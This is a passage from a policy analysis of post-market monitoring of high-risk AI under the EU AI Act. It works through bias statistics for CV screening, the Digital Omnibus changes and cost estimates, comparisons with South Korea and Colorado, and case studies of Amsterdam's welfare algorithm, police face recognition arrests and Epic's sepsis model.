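| Data protection | Late replies to people who ask for their data | Questions that are lawful but that applicants find intrusive |
| Workers' information and consultation | Share of recruiters who can explain what the system does | Staff who understand the system but are afraid to object |
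| Good administration, for a public employer | Share of rejections with specific reasons | Reasons that staff invented afterwards to fit the ranking |

Complaints are easy to count but also easy to misread. Suppose 12 rejected applicants complain in a quarter and recruiters reinstate four of them. That success rate is high enough to justify examining other rejections, but it does not mean that a third of all rejections were wrong, since people with strong CVs may be more likely to complain. If nobody complains in the next quarter, the rankings may have improved, or the employer may have moved the complaints link to a page that applicants rarely visit.

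Many organisations would not have the figure. Only one deployer in FRA's employment group mentioned a complaints procedure. A school in the study sent parents a letter describing the AI analyses as "completely objective", which is unlikely to encourage parents to challenge them.

Monitoring should compare how long a correction takes with how long it would still be useful. If an employer fills a vacancy within 30 days but takes 45 days to decide an appeal, an applicant who wins the appeal can no longer be interviewed for the job. A useful measure is the share of wrong rejections that the employer corrects while the job is still open.

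AI Law Decoded also recommends recording when recruiters override the system. Many overrides in favour of one group may point to bias in the rankings, while very few overrides may mean that recruiters are approving whatever the system recommends.

Interviews can reveal problems that don't appear in any of these records. An applicant who uses a screen reader might explain that the form stopped working on page three, so the employer never received the application and the system never ranked it. Twenty interviews with rejected applicants and people who abandoned the form would be too few to reliably estimate how common a problem is, but they might help the employer decide what to count next.

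### A six-point gap in shortlisting

Suppose that in one quarter 2,000 of the employer's applicants belong to the ethnic majority and 200 to a minority. The employer shortlists 600 majority applicants (30%) and 48 minority applicants (24%). At the majority's rate, it would have shortlisted 60 minority applicants, so the gap of six percentage points amounts to 12 people.

The gap in that quarter is a fact. What the employer doesn't know is whether its hiring process tends to produce such a gap or whether this quarter's applicants happened to differ. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying gaps that are reasonably compatible with the figures:

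gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The square root is about 0.032, so the margin is about 6.3 percentage points on either side.

| Period | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 600 of 2,000 | 48 of 200 | 6 points | −0.3 to 12.3 points |
| Four quarters at the same rates | 2,400 of 8,000 | 192 of 800 | 6 points | 2.9 to 9.1 points |

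The first interval includes zero, so one quarter's figures are compatible with no underlying gap, and equally with a gap of 12 points. An employer that reports "no significant difference" and stops investigating has therefore misunderstood its result. If the true gap were six points, a single quarter's data would produce an interval entirely above zero only about 47% of the time, compared with about 96% for four quarters.

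Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. With 20,000 majority applicants instead of 2,000, the margin would shrink only from 6.3 to 6.0 points. The employer needs more data about minority applicants, which it can get by waiting or by combining its figures with those of other employers that use the same software.

At the same rates, another 36 people from the smaller group would miss the shortlist during three more quarters of waiting. The system may also change in that time. If an update in the third quarter caused the gap, a yearly average would understate it by including two quarters of normal results. Four similar employers could reach the narrower interval in a single quarter by pooling their figures, if they all use the same version of the system.

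Pooling becomes more important for combinations of characteristics. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines Article 27 with a focus on intersectionality, the way characteristics such as sex and ethnicity can combine to disadvantage someone. If half the 200 minority applicants are women, the margin for comparing those 100 women with the majority rises to about 8.6 points, so an employer could easily miss a serious problem that affects only minority women.

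Monitoring can also produce false alarms. An employer that tests each quarter separately at the 95% level has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if its process has no underlying gap. It should decide beforehand when to test and which groups to compare. It can still investigate a suspicious quarter without waiting a year for a narrower confidence interval, for instance by submitting identical CVs under different names.

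A fixed ratio is simpler but cruder. Under the US "four-fifths rule", a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning of adverse impact. In the CV example, 24% divided by 30% is exactly 80%, so the employer passes, but it would fail if one fewer minority applicant were shortlisted. The rule also gives the same result for one quarter's data as for four quarters' data at the same rates. As *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes, passing the rule does not guarantee that a procedure is free from adverse impact even under US law, and the rule is not a test in EU law.

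### Why a gap is not proof of discrimination

Even a gap that chance cannot explain may have an innocent cause. Suppose the employer breaks the quarter's figures down by job:

| Job | Larger group shortlisted | Smaller group shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Payroll assistant | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| Total | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |

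The rates are identical within each job. The overall gap arises because most of the smaller group applied for the more competitive job. The employer might still ask why so few of that group applied to be receptionists, but changing the rankings would not help. Pooling the figures can also hide a real gap, so employers should compare the groups within each job before combining the results.

Suppose the jobs do not explain the gap. Recruiters review all 200 CVs from the smaller group and a random 200 from the larger one, without seeing names or rankings, and judge 60 people in each group to be qualified. Of these, 6 in the larger group (10%) and 15 in the smaller group (25%) missed the shortlist. This 15-point error gap has a wide interval, from about 2 to 28 points, but it is much stronger evidence of unfair treatment than the original gap because it compares only people the recruiters judged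 qualified.

A random sample of 200 CVs from all applicants, as in the earlier accuracy check, would include only about 18 people from the smaller group, so the employer has to sample that group separately. If the recruiters underrate the same candidates as the system does, the error gap will also look smaller than it is.

A system can produce a gap in outcomes between groups without a gap in errors. If 30% of one group and 20% of another were qualified for a job, a system that made no mistakes would produce a ten-point gap in shortlisting and no gap in errors. To close the outcome gap, the employer would have to shortlist unqualified people or reject qualified ones. The employer should track both kinds of gap and decide how it will respond to each before it sees the results.

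A requirement that disadvantages one group, such as fluent German for a receptionist in Munich, can be lawful if the job really needs it. But statistics can matter long before a final judgment, because under the EU's equality directives, an employer has to prove that it did not discriminate once an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination.

### Testing for bias without exposing sensitive data

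All these calculations assume that the employer knows which group each applicant belongs to. Employers often do not know, partly because of data protection law. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may normally process only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so employers can compare those groups more easily. An interviewee in FRA's employment group called this "a paradox", because proving that a company does not discriminate requires the data that it is supposed to avoid.

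Some companies test for bias using substitutes for data they lack. One provider told FRA that it uses nationality to test for ethnic bias, because CVs often do not state ethnicity. This will miss bias against ethnic minority applicants who are citizens of the country where they apply.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, deployers' actions can also cause bias. Since the article covers other systems too, an employer can use it now without first determining whether its system already counts as high-risk.

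For a deployer, the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
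- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Under the first condition, the employer should consider testing with fictional CVs before it asks real applicants about their ethnicity. Such a test can show whether a name changes a ranking, but it may miss bias linked to other things that differ between groups, such as schools or career breaks, which would give the employer a good reason to ask. It should keep the answers away from recruiters and remember that people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer.

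The ban on sharing makes pooling data harder. The employer cannot send the software company a list of applicants with their ethnic origins, but it can send totals such as "48 of 200". For an employer with three minority applicants, a total of "one of three" might reveal who they are. Small employers therefore need a way to combine their totals without identifying anyone, but Article 4a does not provide one.

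Deletion involves a similar compromise. The employer can delete individual answers after each quarter and keep the totals, which are enough to calculate the four-quarter interval. But unless it breaks the totals down by job before deleting the answers, it can't check later whether the jobs explained the gap.

Article 4a states that its permission for deployers does not oblige them to look for bias. An employer that would rather not know about a gap can choose not to ask for the data, although it must still comply with equality law.

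### The objection that rights are not metrics

A critic could object that if rights take shape through individual cases, as the legal scholars argue, a shortlisting gap measures them no better than an accuracy figure does. An employer could shortlist 30% of applicants in both groups and still reject a woman because of her religion. Employers can also manipulate the figure. The employer in the example could close its six-point gap by adding 12 minority applicants to the shortlist and never interviewing them.

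The objection is right that a small gap does not show that an employer respects people's rights, and a team that treats it as a pass mark will miss individual injustices. But without figures, the employer would have only individual complaints, and an applicant who sees only her own rejection cannot tell whether people like her are rejected more often. In the error check above, the employer used the figures to find 15 qualified people who missed the shortlist. It should now read those 15 CVs, find out what happened in each case and correct the decisions it still can.

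Rating each right separately also helps, because in a combined score excellent data protection could make up for serious discrimination. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the Commission's method for EU-funded AI researchers rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights.

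Some effects that matter to people may not involve a legal right. A Dutch participant told FRA that they would not like to talk only to a computer. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, advises researchers to consider people's rights and also whether an AI system fits the values of the communities where people will use it. An employer could learn whether a system fits those values from interviews, but not from shortlisting figures.

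Predictability is a harder problem for the rights-based view. Two careful inspectors could disagree about whether a six-point gap is justified, and the AI Act sets no maximum gap, so a provider cannot know in advance which result will satisfy an authority. The employer also cannot tell from the gap alone whether it comes from the rankings, the unread rejections or the mix of jobs, and needs the logs and the documented purpose to find out.

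## The case for lighter and more flexible duties

The case for lighter duties starts from the expense companies face when they do not know what will satisfy an authority. Most supporters accept that someone should monitor high-risk AI systems after launch, but they argue that detailed rules divert too much of a company's limited time and money to forms, legal advice and duplicate reports. They would let each provider decide how to monitor its own system, and would not enforce a duty until companies know how to meet it.

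### Late standards, fixed costs and overlapping laws

Events gave this view a good deal of support. The European standards bodies missed their 31 August 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards, and many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The European Commission reports both delays in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which explains the reasoning behind the Digital Omnibus. A software company preparing for the original start date of August 2026 would have had to guess what a good monitoring system looked like, and some countries would have had no designated authority for it to consult.

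Trade associations made the same point. EAIF (2025), which speaks for AI start-ups and smaller firms, doubted that the standards would be fully available in time. The president of SMEunited, which represents small businesses, said that these businesses "must be able to rely on clear rules and adapted tools" before starting on compliance, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025).

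Smaller firms also spread fixed costs over fewer sales. In its impact assessment for the original Act, the Commission estimated a maximum compliance cost of around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. A cost of €10,000 comes to €20 per customer for a provider with 500 customers and €2,000 per customer for a start-up with five.

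The AI Act's monitoring duties also overlap with those in other laws. Medical device law, for example, already requires manufacturers to keep a risk file and monitor their products. If the AI Act makes them do similar work in a different format, patients gain little from the second set of documents.

The argument most relevant to monitoring is the one against uniform forms. Businesses told the European Commission that post-market monitoring methods vary greatly between sectors, and that they were worried about binding rules on how to do it. Monitoring an insulin pump requires alerts within minutes, while monitoring a CV-ranking system requires comparisons over several months. A form that covered both would contain fields that are useless to one company or the other, and filling them in would take employees' time away from monitoring work such as reading rejected CVs.

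Still, smaller firms complained most about uncertainty. When the Commission asked a panel of them about difficulties with the Act, 30% mentioned doubts about its scope and the rules that apply, and 18% mentioned access to standards, guidance or other tools. Only 12% mentioned a lack of resources, and 8% mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplication. Those answers are stronger evidence for clearer instructions than for fewer duties. A small firm might even want a good template, since it would not have to write a monitoring plan from scratch.

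### Where the savings estimates come from

The Commission advertised large savings. In its announcement of the whole digital package, which also covers data and cybersecurity law, the European Commission (2025) said that businesses could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. For the AI part, the staff document gives a total of about €297 million to €433 million a year, including a small saving for public authorities:

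| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among staff | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay the high-risk rules until standards are ready | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
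| End registration of systems exempt from the high-risk category | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |

More than half of the total comes from AI literacy (staff training), which applied to every company using AI and has little to do with monitoring high-risk systems. The change to monitoring plans has no estimate. The European Commission acknowledges that it had no reliable evidence for pricing its other measures, and that most of the Act was too new for anyone to have measured compliance costs.

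The 34% comes from a survey on how much more compliance would cost without standards, taken among companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early. One fifth of respondents expected an increase of over 80%, 13.33% expected 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. Taking 80% for the top group, the midpoint for the other two, and zero for those who gave no figure gives an average of 34%. Leaving out those who gave no figure raises the average to about 57%.

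The estimate may be too low, but it also rests on little data. The survey had 44 responses, and respondents could choose which sections to answer. Percentages such as 13.33% and 26.67% fit a group of 15 or 30 companies, which is a very small sample for figures that are then multiplied by hundreds of millions of euros. The saving is also temporary, because companies avoid the extra cost only while the standards are missing.

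The Commission's figure for small mid-caps doesn't follow from its assumptions. It starts with 38,000 such firms and assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk rules affect 10% of the developers. That gives about 520 firms rather than 1,250, and a saving of about €1 million rather than €2.5 million.

The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, called the savings estimates for the digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided" while the AI amendments were still under negotiation. It warned that negative effects could outweigh the savings, that some amendments could create loopholes, and that looser rules could strengthen large foreign technology companies. The criticism of one-sidedness is fair for the AI part, because the staff document gives a monetary estimate of what companies save but not of what people lose if discrimination goes unnoticed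 for longer.

Paperwork may not be the largest cost. In the CV example, reviewing 2,000 rejections a quarter at five minutes each takes about 667 hours a year. At €40 an hour, the rate the Commission uses for registration work, that is nearly €27,000 a year for one employer. The employer would have spent more time on CVs without the software, so the review reduces what the software saves rather than adding a new expense. But simplifying the forms would not reduce this cost, and an employer looking for savings will be tempted to cut the review first.

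### What the Digital Omnibus changed for monitoring

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for post-market monitoring plans. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The amended Article 72 refers only to "a template", and the word "voluntary" appears only in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles. In the Official Journal of the European Union, legislators justify the change by arguing that the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary and that providers should be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation.

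The plan is still compulsory, but the provider can choose its format, which may make plans hard to compare. If one provider of hiring software reports the share of rejections that recruiters review and another reports only server uptime, an authority cannot tell which product's safeguards work better. The guidance could avoid much of this problem by recommending that every plan cover who uses the system, for which decisions and with how much human review, and leaving the rest to the provider. Providers would not have to follow this recommendation, but an authority could reasonably ask a provider why it had not.

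Small mid-caps can now use the simplified technical documentation form already available to small and medium-sized companies, which generally have fewer than 250 employees. Companies that choose the simplified route must use the Commission's form, and outside assessment bodies must accept it. The Act previously let only microenterprises simplify parts of their quality management system. That option now covers all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises, which the Commission estimates adds about 7,000 providers.

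How much this affects monitoring depends on guidelines that the Commission still has to write. If they simplify the monitoring procedures in a quality management system too much, a small provider would have a duty to monitor but no clear routine for doing it. Under the law, the guidelines must not lower the level of protection. For a company of ten people, a sensible simplification would let one person hold several roles but still require the company to name the person who reads customers' complaints.

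The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where equally protective product law makes some of the Act's requirements unnecessary for products such as lifts and medical devices. Post-market monitoring stays compulsory, but the Commission can limit the rules on automatic logs. A badly drafted exemption could therefore require a manufacturer to analyse data that its product no longer has to record.

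The transfer of machinery to its own law went further, and the staff document does not list it among the Commission's proposed measures. It became one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026). Supporters argued that applying the Act on top of machinery law would duplicate rules and hinder innovation.

The Commission must carry over into machinery law the AI Act's articles on monitoring by providers, but it need not carry over Article 26, which covers deployers. A manufacturer of an AI-controlled press will have to collect data on how the press performs, but the factory that runs it will have no duty under the AI Act to monitor it and report problems. Workplace safety law may fill part of that gap, but the manufacturer still loses a source of information that providers of hiring software have under the Act.

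### Which objections still apply to the final law

Much of the published criticism concerns the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which legislators changed considerably before they adopted it:

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems that providers consider exempt | No registration | Registration with less information |
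| AI literacy | Authorities encourage companies to train staff | Companies must support training but need not guarantee a level |
| Sensitive data for bias testing | Allowed if necessary | Allowed if strictly necessary |
| Start of the high-risk rules | Depends on standards and guidance, with a latest date | Fixed dates |
| Monitoring plan | Voluntary guidance replaces the binding template | Same, with a deadline for the guidance |

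The most detailed official criticism came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported less bureaucracy as long as it did not weaken people's rights. It has no section on the monitoring template, and its objections concern other changes, some of which affect monitoring indirectly.

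Registration is the clearest case. A provider that decides its hiring tool performs only a narrow procedural task escapes the high-risk duties, including monitoring. The Commission saw no reason to make such providers register, since their systems pose no significant risk. The EDPB and EDPS replied that without registration, providers would be less accountable and could claim the exemption without examining it critically. This objection is strong because an authority can hardly question an exemption it doesn't know about, and the Commission estimated the saving at only €100 per company.

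Legislators largely accepted it. Providers must still register exempt systems, but they no longer have to publish a short summary of why the exemption applies. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, so it is mainly the public and customers who lose access to this information. The EDPB and EDPS had wanted both groups to see the provider's grounds, partly so that customers could check a system before buying it.

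The two bodies wanted companies to keep the full AI literacy duty because training makes staff more aware of AI's ethical and social risks. The final law is a compromise. Article 26 will still require the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary training, whatever happens to the general duty, so the change should matter less for high-risk systems than for others.

The EDPB and EDPS's objection to the delay applies in full to the final law. They accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were at least partly objective, but were concerned about its effect on rights while AI develops quickly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as those on transparency. Legislators instead postponed the main duties on high-risk systems together. In the CV example, the employer can process about 11,700 applications during the extra 16 months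 without any duty under Article 26 to monitor the system.

The European Commission argued that applying the rules on time might have been unfeasible or extremely costly, which would have restricted companies' freedom to conduct a business, and that protecting other rights later was proportionate. This argument is persuasive for duties that depend on missing standards but weaker for simple ones, since an employer doesn't need a European standard to keep its logs for six months or to tell applicants that software ranks them.

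Before the proposal came out, consumer groups and other NGOs worried instead that a slower timetable could discourage companies from investing in compliance. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 did pay for compliance earlier than competitors that waited. Freshfields advises clients not to use the extra time as a reason for further delay, because the underlying duties have not changed.

Industry did not get everything it wanted either. KIBV (2026), a German AI association, had welcomed the idea of starting the high-risk rules only once support was in place. Instead, the rules will start in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are late again. A fixed date is less comfortable for providers but easier to plan for, and it removes any advantage in delaying the standards.

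### South Korea and Colorado

Two governments outside the EU have also tried lighter approaches. South Korea passed a broad law but put off most of its enforcement, and Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one before the original took effect.

| | European Union | South Korea | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | High-risk rules for hiring tools start in December 2027 | In force since 22 January 2026 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
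| Main duties after launch | Providers analyse performance, deployers monitor use, and both report serious incidents | User protection, human oversight and records | Notices, records and human review |
| Assessment of effects on rights | Some deployers, before first use | Companies must make an effort, before launch | No required impact assessment |
| Enforcement | National authorities and the AI Office | Most investigations and fines deferred for at least a year | Attorney general, up to $20,000 per violation |

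South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates "high-impact" AI, its counterpart to the EU's high-risk category. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), companies must create and carry out a plan to protect users, provide for human intervention and supervision, and document what they do to keep the system safe and trustworthy. They must also make efforts to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they build it into a product or service. Supervision continues after launch, but Cooley's summary includes no equivalent of the EU provider's duty to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. A separate set of duties, including risk management over the whole life cycle, applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever their purpose.

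The Korean ministry in charge describes its approach as "minimum regulation". According to the US International Trade Administration, it is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Meanwhile, it runs a help desk and has published guidelines, including on which systems count as high-impact. This approach addresses the complaint of small European firms quite well, since it lets companies ask questions before they face fines.

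An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is much more critical. It quotes official documents that describe the intended effect of the grace period as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The exception for serious harm is an important safeguard, but it works best for harm that is already visible. The ministry will hear about a death through the news, but it may not hear about a ranking system that quietly disadvantages one group that way. Routine investigations are one way to find such a system, but they are on hold.

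Colorado's 2024 law was closer to the EU model. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care, with duties that included annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and notifying the attorney general of algorithmic discrimination, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. These duties never applied because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to start on 30 June.

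Colorado's political reasons for replacing its AI law resemble those in Europe. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to mounting concern about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own rules. A bipartisan legislative committee then recommended the changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI might delay the new law's start date.

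Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job. It dropped the annual assessments and the general duty of care. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarizes the remaining duties as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) adds that the new law omits the earlier bias audit requirements.

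Suppose a Denver employer has the same six-point shortlisting gap as in the earlier example. A rejected applicant who learns that software influenced the decision may get a person to review her case, which could help her sooner than an annual assessment would. But she sees only her own rejection, and the employer no longer has to do the yearly assessment that might have revealed the gap. The attorney general still has to write detailed rules. If they require employers to keep each ranking with the final decision, an investigator could at least calculate the gap later.

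## Does real use depart from documented use?

Lighter duties are a reasonable bet if organisations mostly use high-risk AI as documented and get the results its makers promised. To check whether they do, an investigator needs the documents and records of what happened afterwards. Outsiders rarely get both, but they did for a welfare system in Amsterdam, face recognition in US police departments and a model that predicts sepsis in US hospitals.

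### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check scored applications for welfare benefits so that Amsterdam's investigators could concentrate on those most likely to contain serious errors. The city described it in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. Its scores would only be advisory. An enforcement employee would check each flagged application, a colleague would investigate those that deserved it, and someone from another department would make the final decision.

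Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained versions of the model and data on its results. Their account, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes unusually careful preparation. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. In a test in May 2022, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The team then changed the weight given to each group's past cases in training, and the gap nearly disappeared. The city waited until after this correction to try the model on applicants who could face real consequences.

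The pilot results contradicted all three advantages that the city had published, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

| Claim in the register | Result in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants |
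| Picks out applications worth investigating better than staff do | Did about as well as the old process |
| Leads to fewer unnecessary investigations | Mostly led to more investigations |

Neither account suggests that staff skipped the documented steps, so a check on how they used the model would probably have found nothing wrong. The city saw the problem because it had decided beforehand to track bias and effectiveness. According to the register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023; Lighthouse Reports says June to August. On either dating, the city stopped the project within about eight months of the pilot's start, in late November. By then it had run nearly 1,600 applications through the model and spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

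Monitoring was easier for Amsterdam because it was both provider and deployer. It had made the promises, held the model and knew how the investigations ended. A company that sells software to hundreds of employers would have to ask each of them for the outcomes.

Even so, Lighthouse Reports found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not included in its bias analysis.

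The 22% gap could be due to chance, depending on how often the model wrongly flagged people. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the margin of error on that 2.2-point gap would be about 3.1 points, so chance could explain it. If the rates were 25% and 30.5%, the margin would be about 4.4 points on a 5.5-point gap, and chance would be a poor explanation. According to the project's manager, the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. That uncertainty was a good reason to stop a system promoted as fair, but it doesn't prove that the system was unfair.

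The excess of investigations is easier to explain than the reversal of the bias. More than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set too low a score for flagging applicants, which it could have corrected.

The comparison with caseworkers is less certain. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period. Those results also showed bias against women and Dutch nationals, and the city returned to the old screening when it dropped the model.

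The register's fairness claim would have been hard to check in any case, because it doesn't name a measure. The city measured the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Its first model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants (17.7%) than Dutch applicants (13.7%). But among the people flagged, the same model was wrong more often about Dutch applicants (39.6%) than non-Dutch applicants (33.3%).

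Amsterdam last changed the register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after it ended the pilot. The entry marks the system as out of use but still presents it as fairer and more accurate than staff. Anyone who relied on the documentation alone would conclude that the city had abandoned a system that worked.

### Police and face recognition

Many US police departments have a rule that a face recognition match is only a lead, and that officers must find other evidence before arresting anyone. *Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) examined usable records from 23 departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's policy.

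Police in the St. Louis area arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021 after a facial recognition search. The city's policy warned that matches were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision", and the software's manual called for a high-quality image. A detective still uploaded a blurry picture of an attacker in a hood and a surgical mask, and the software returned several lookalikes, including Gatlin. The victim had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing, but he picked Gatlin out of a set of photos after an officer prompted him.

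Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. His public defender noticed the face recognition search in a police report and challenged it. In February 2024, a judge watched a recording of the photo lineup and threw out the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month, more than two and a half years after the arrest.

In their defence, some police departments told The Washington Post that officers can judge for themselves whether two photos show the same person, and a Kentucky prosecutor said that officers must be allowed to use common sense. An uncorroborated arrest can also catch the right person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of the people arrested pleaded guilty to theft.

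Facial recognition software searches for faces that resemble the suspect's, so an innocent person it selects is likely to look right to an officer or a witness too. A second look at the photo is therefore not independent evidence. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after going straight from a match to a photo lineup. The EU's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match would not fix this, because both could be looking at the same lookalike.

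Later cases follow the same pattern. An officer in Reno, Nevada, testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that he had none, according to a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Angela Lipps spent six months in jail after software linked her to bank fraud, according to Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026). Fargo has asked a federal judge to dismiss her suit, Electric 94.9 reports in *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

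Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective over the face recognition match used in the case. In November 2026 a federal judge let the lawsuit proceed, writing that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the case. Osorio's complaint, summarised in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), cites the department's policy that matches are only leads. Kentucky League of Cities (2025) publishes policy text for police with much the same limit.

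An Ohio trial court suppressed evidence after a detective allegedly concealed the use of face recognition, but an appeals court reversed the order in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

Better accuracy figures would not have exposed this misuse. The software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photos. Police in Miami wrongfully arrested Jason Vernau after it correctly identified him as the man in a bank's video. He was a customer cashing a legitimate check, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. His arrest would have appeared as a success in a performance log. Accuracy still matters, because federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men.

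The most direct check would compare use with the policy. A department could link every search to any arrest that followed and require the officer to record the independent evidence before the arrest. A supervisor could then see if that evidence was missing before anyone was jailed. Few departments keep such records, and police can leave the search out of their paperwork entirely. In Gatlin's case, police wrote in the complaint only that he "has been identified".

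A department's logs may also miss searches that someone else ran. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran the search. Police in two of the three Maryland counties involved were told only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI* reports that police in Austin and San Francisco avoided local bans by asking neighbouring agencies to search for them, so their own systems would have shown no searches.

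Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021. Her case became public almost five years later. Detroit settled a lawsuit over another wrongful arrest and now bars officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup. Indiana has enacted a similar rule.

### The Epic sepsis model, then and now

In an older example, a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, did not perform as documented. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

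Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays and called this "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, as Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

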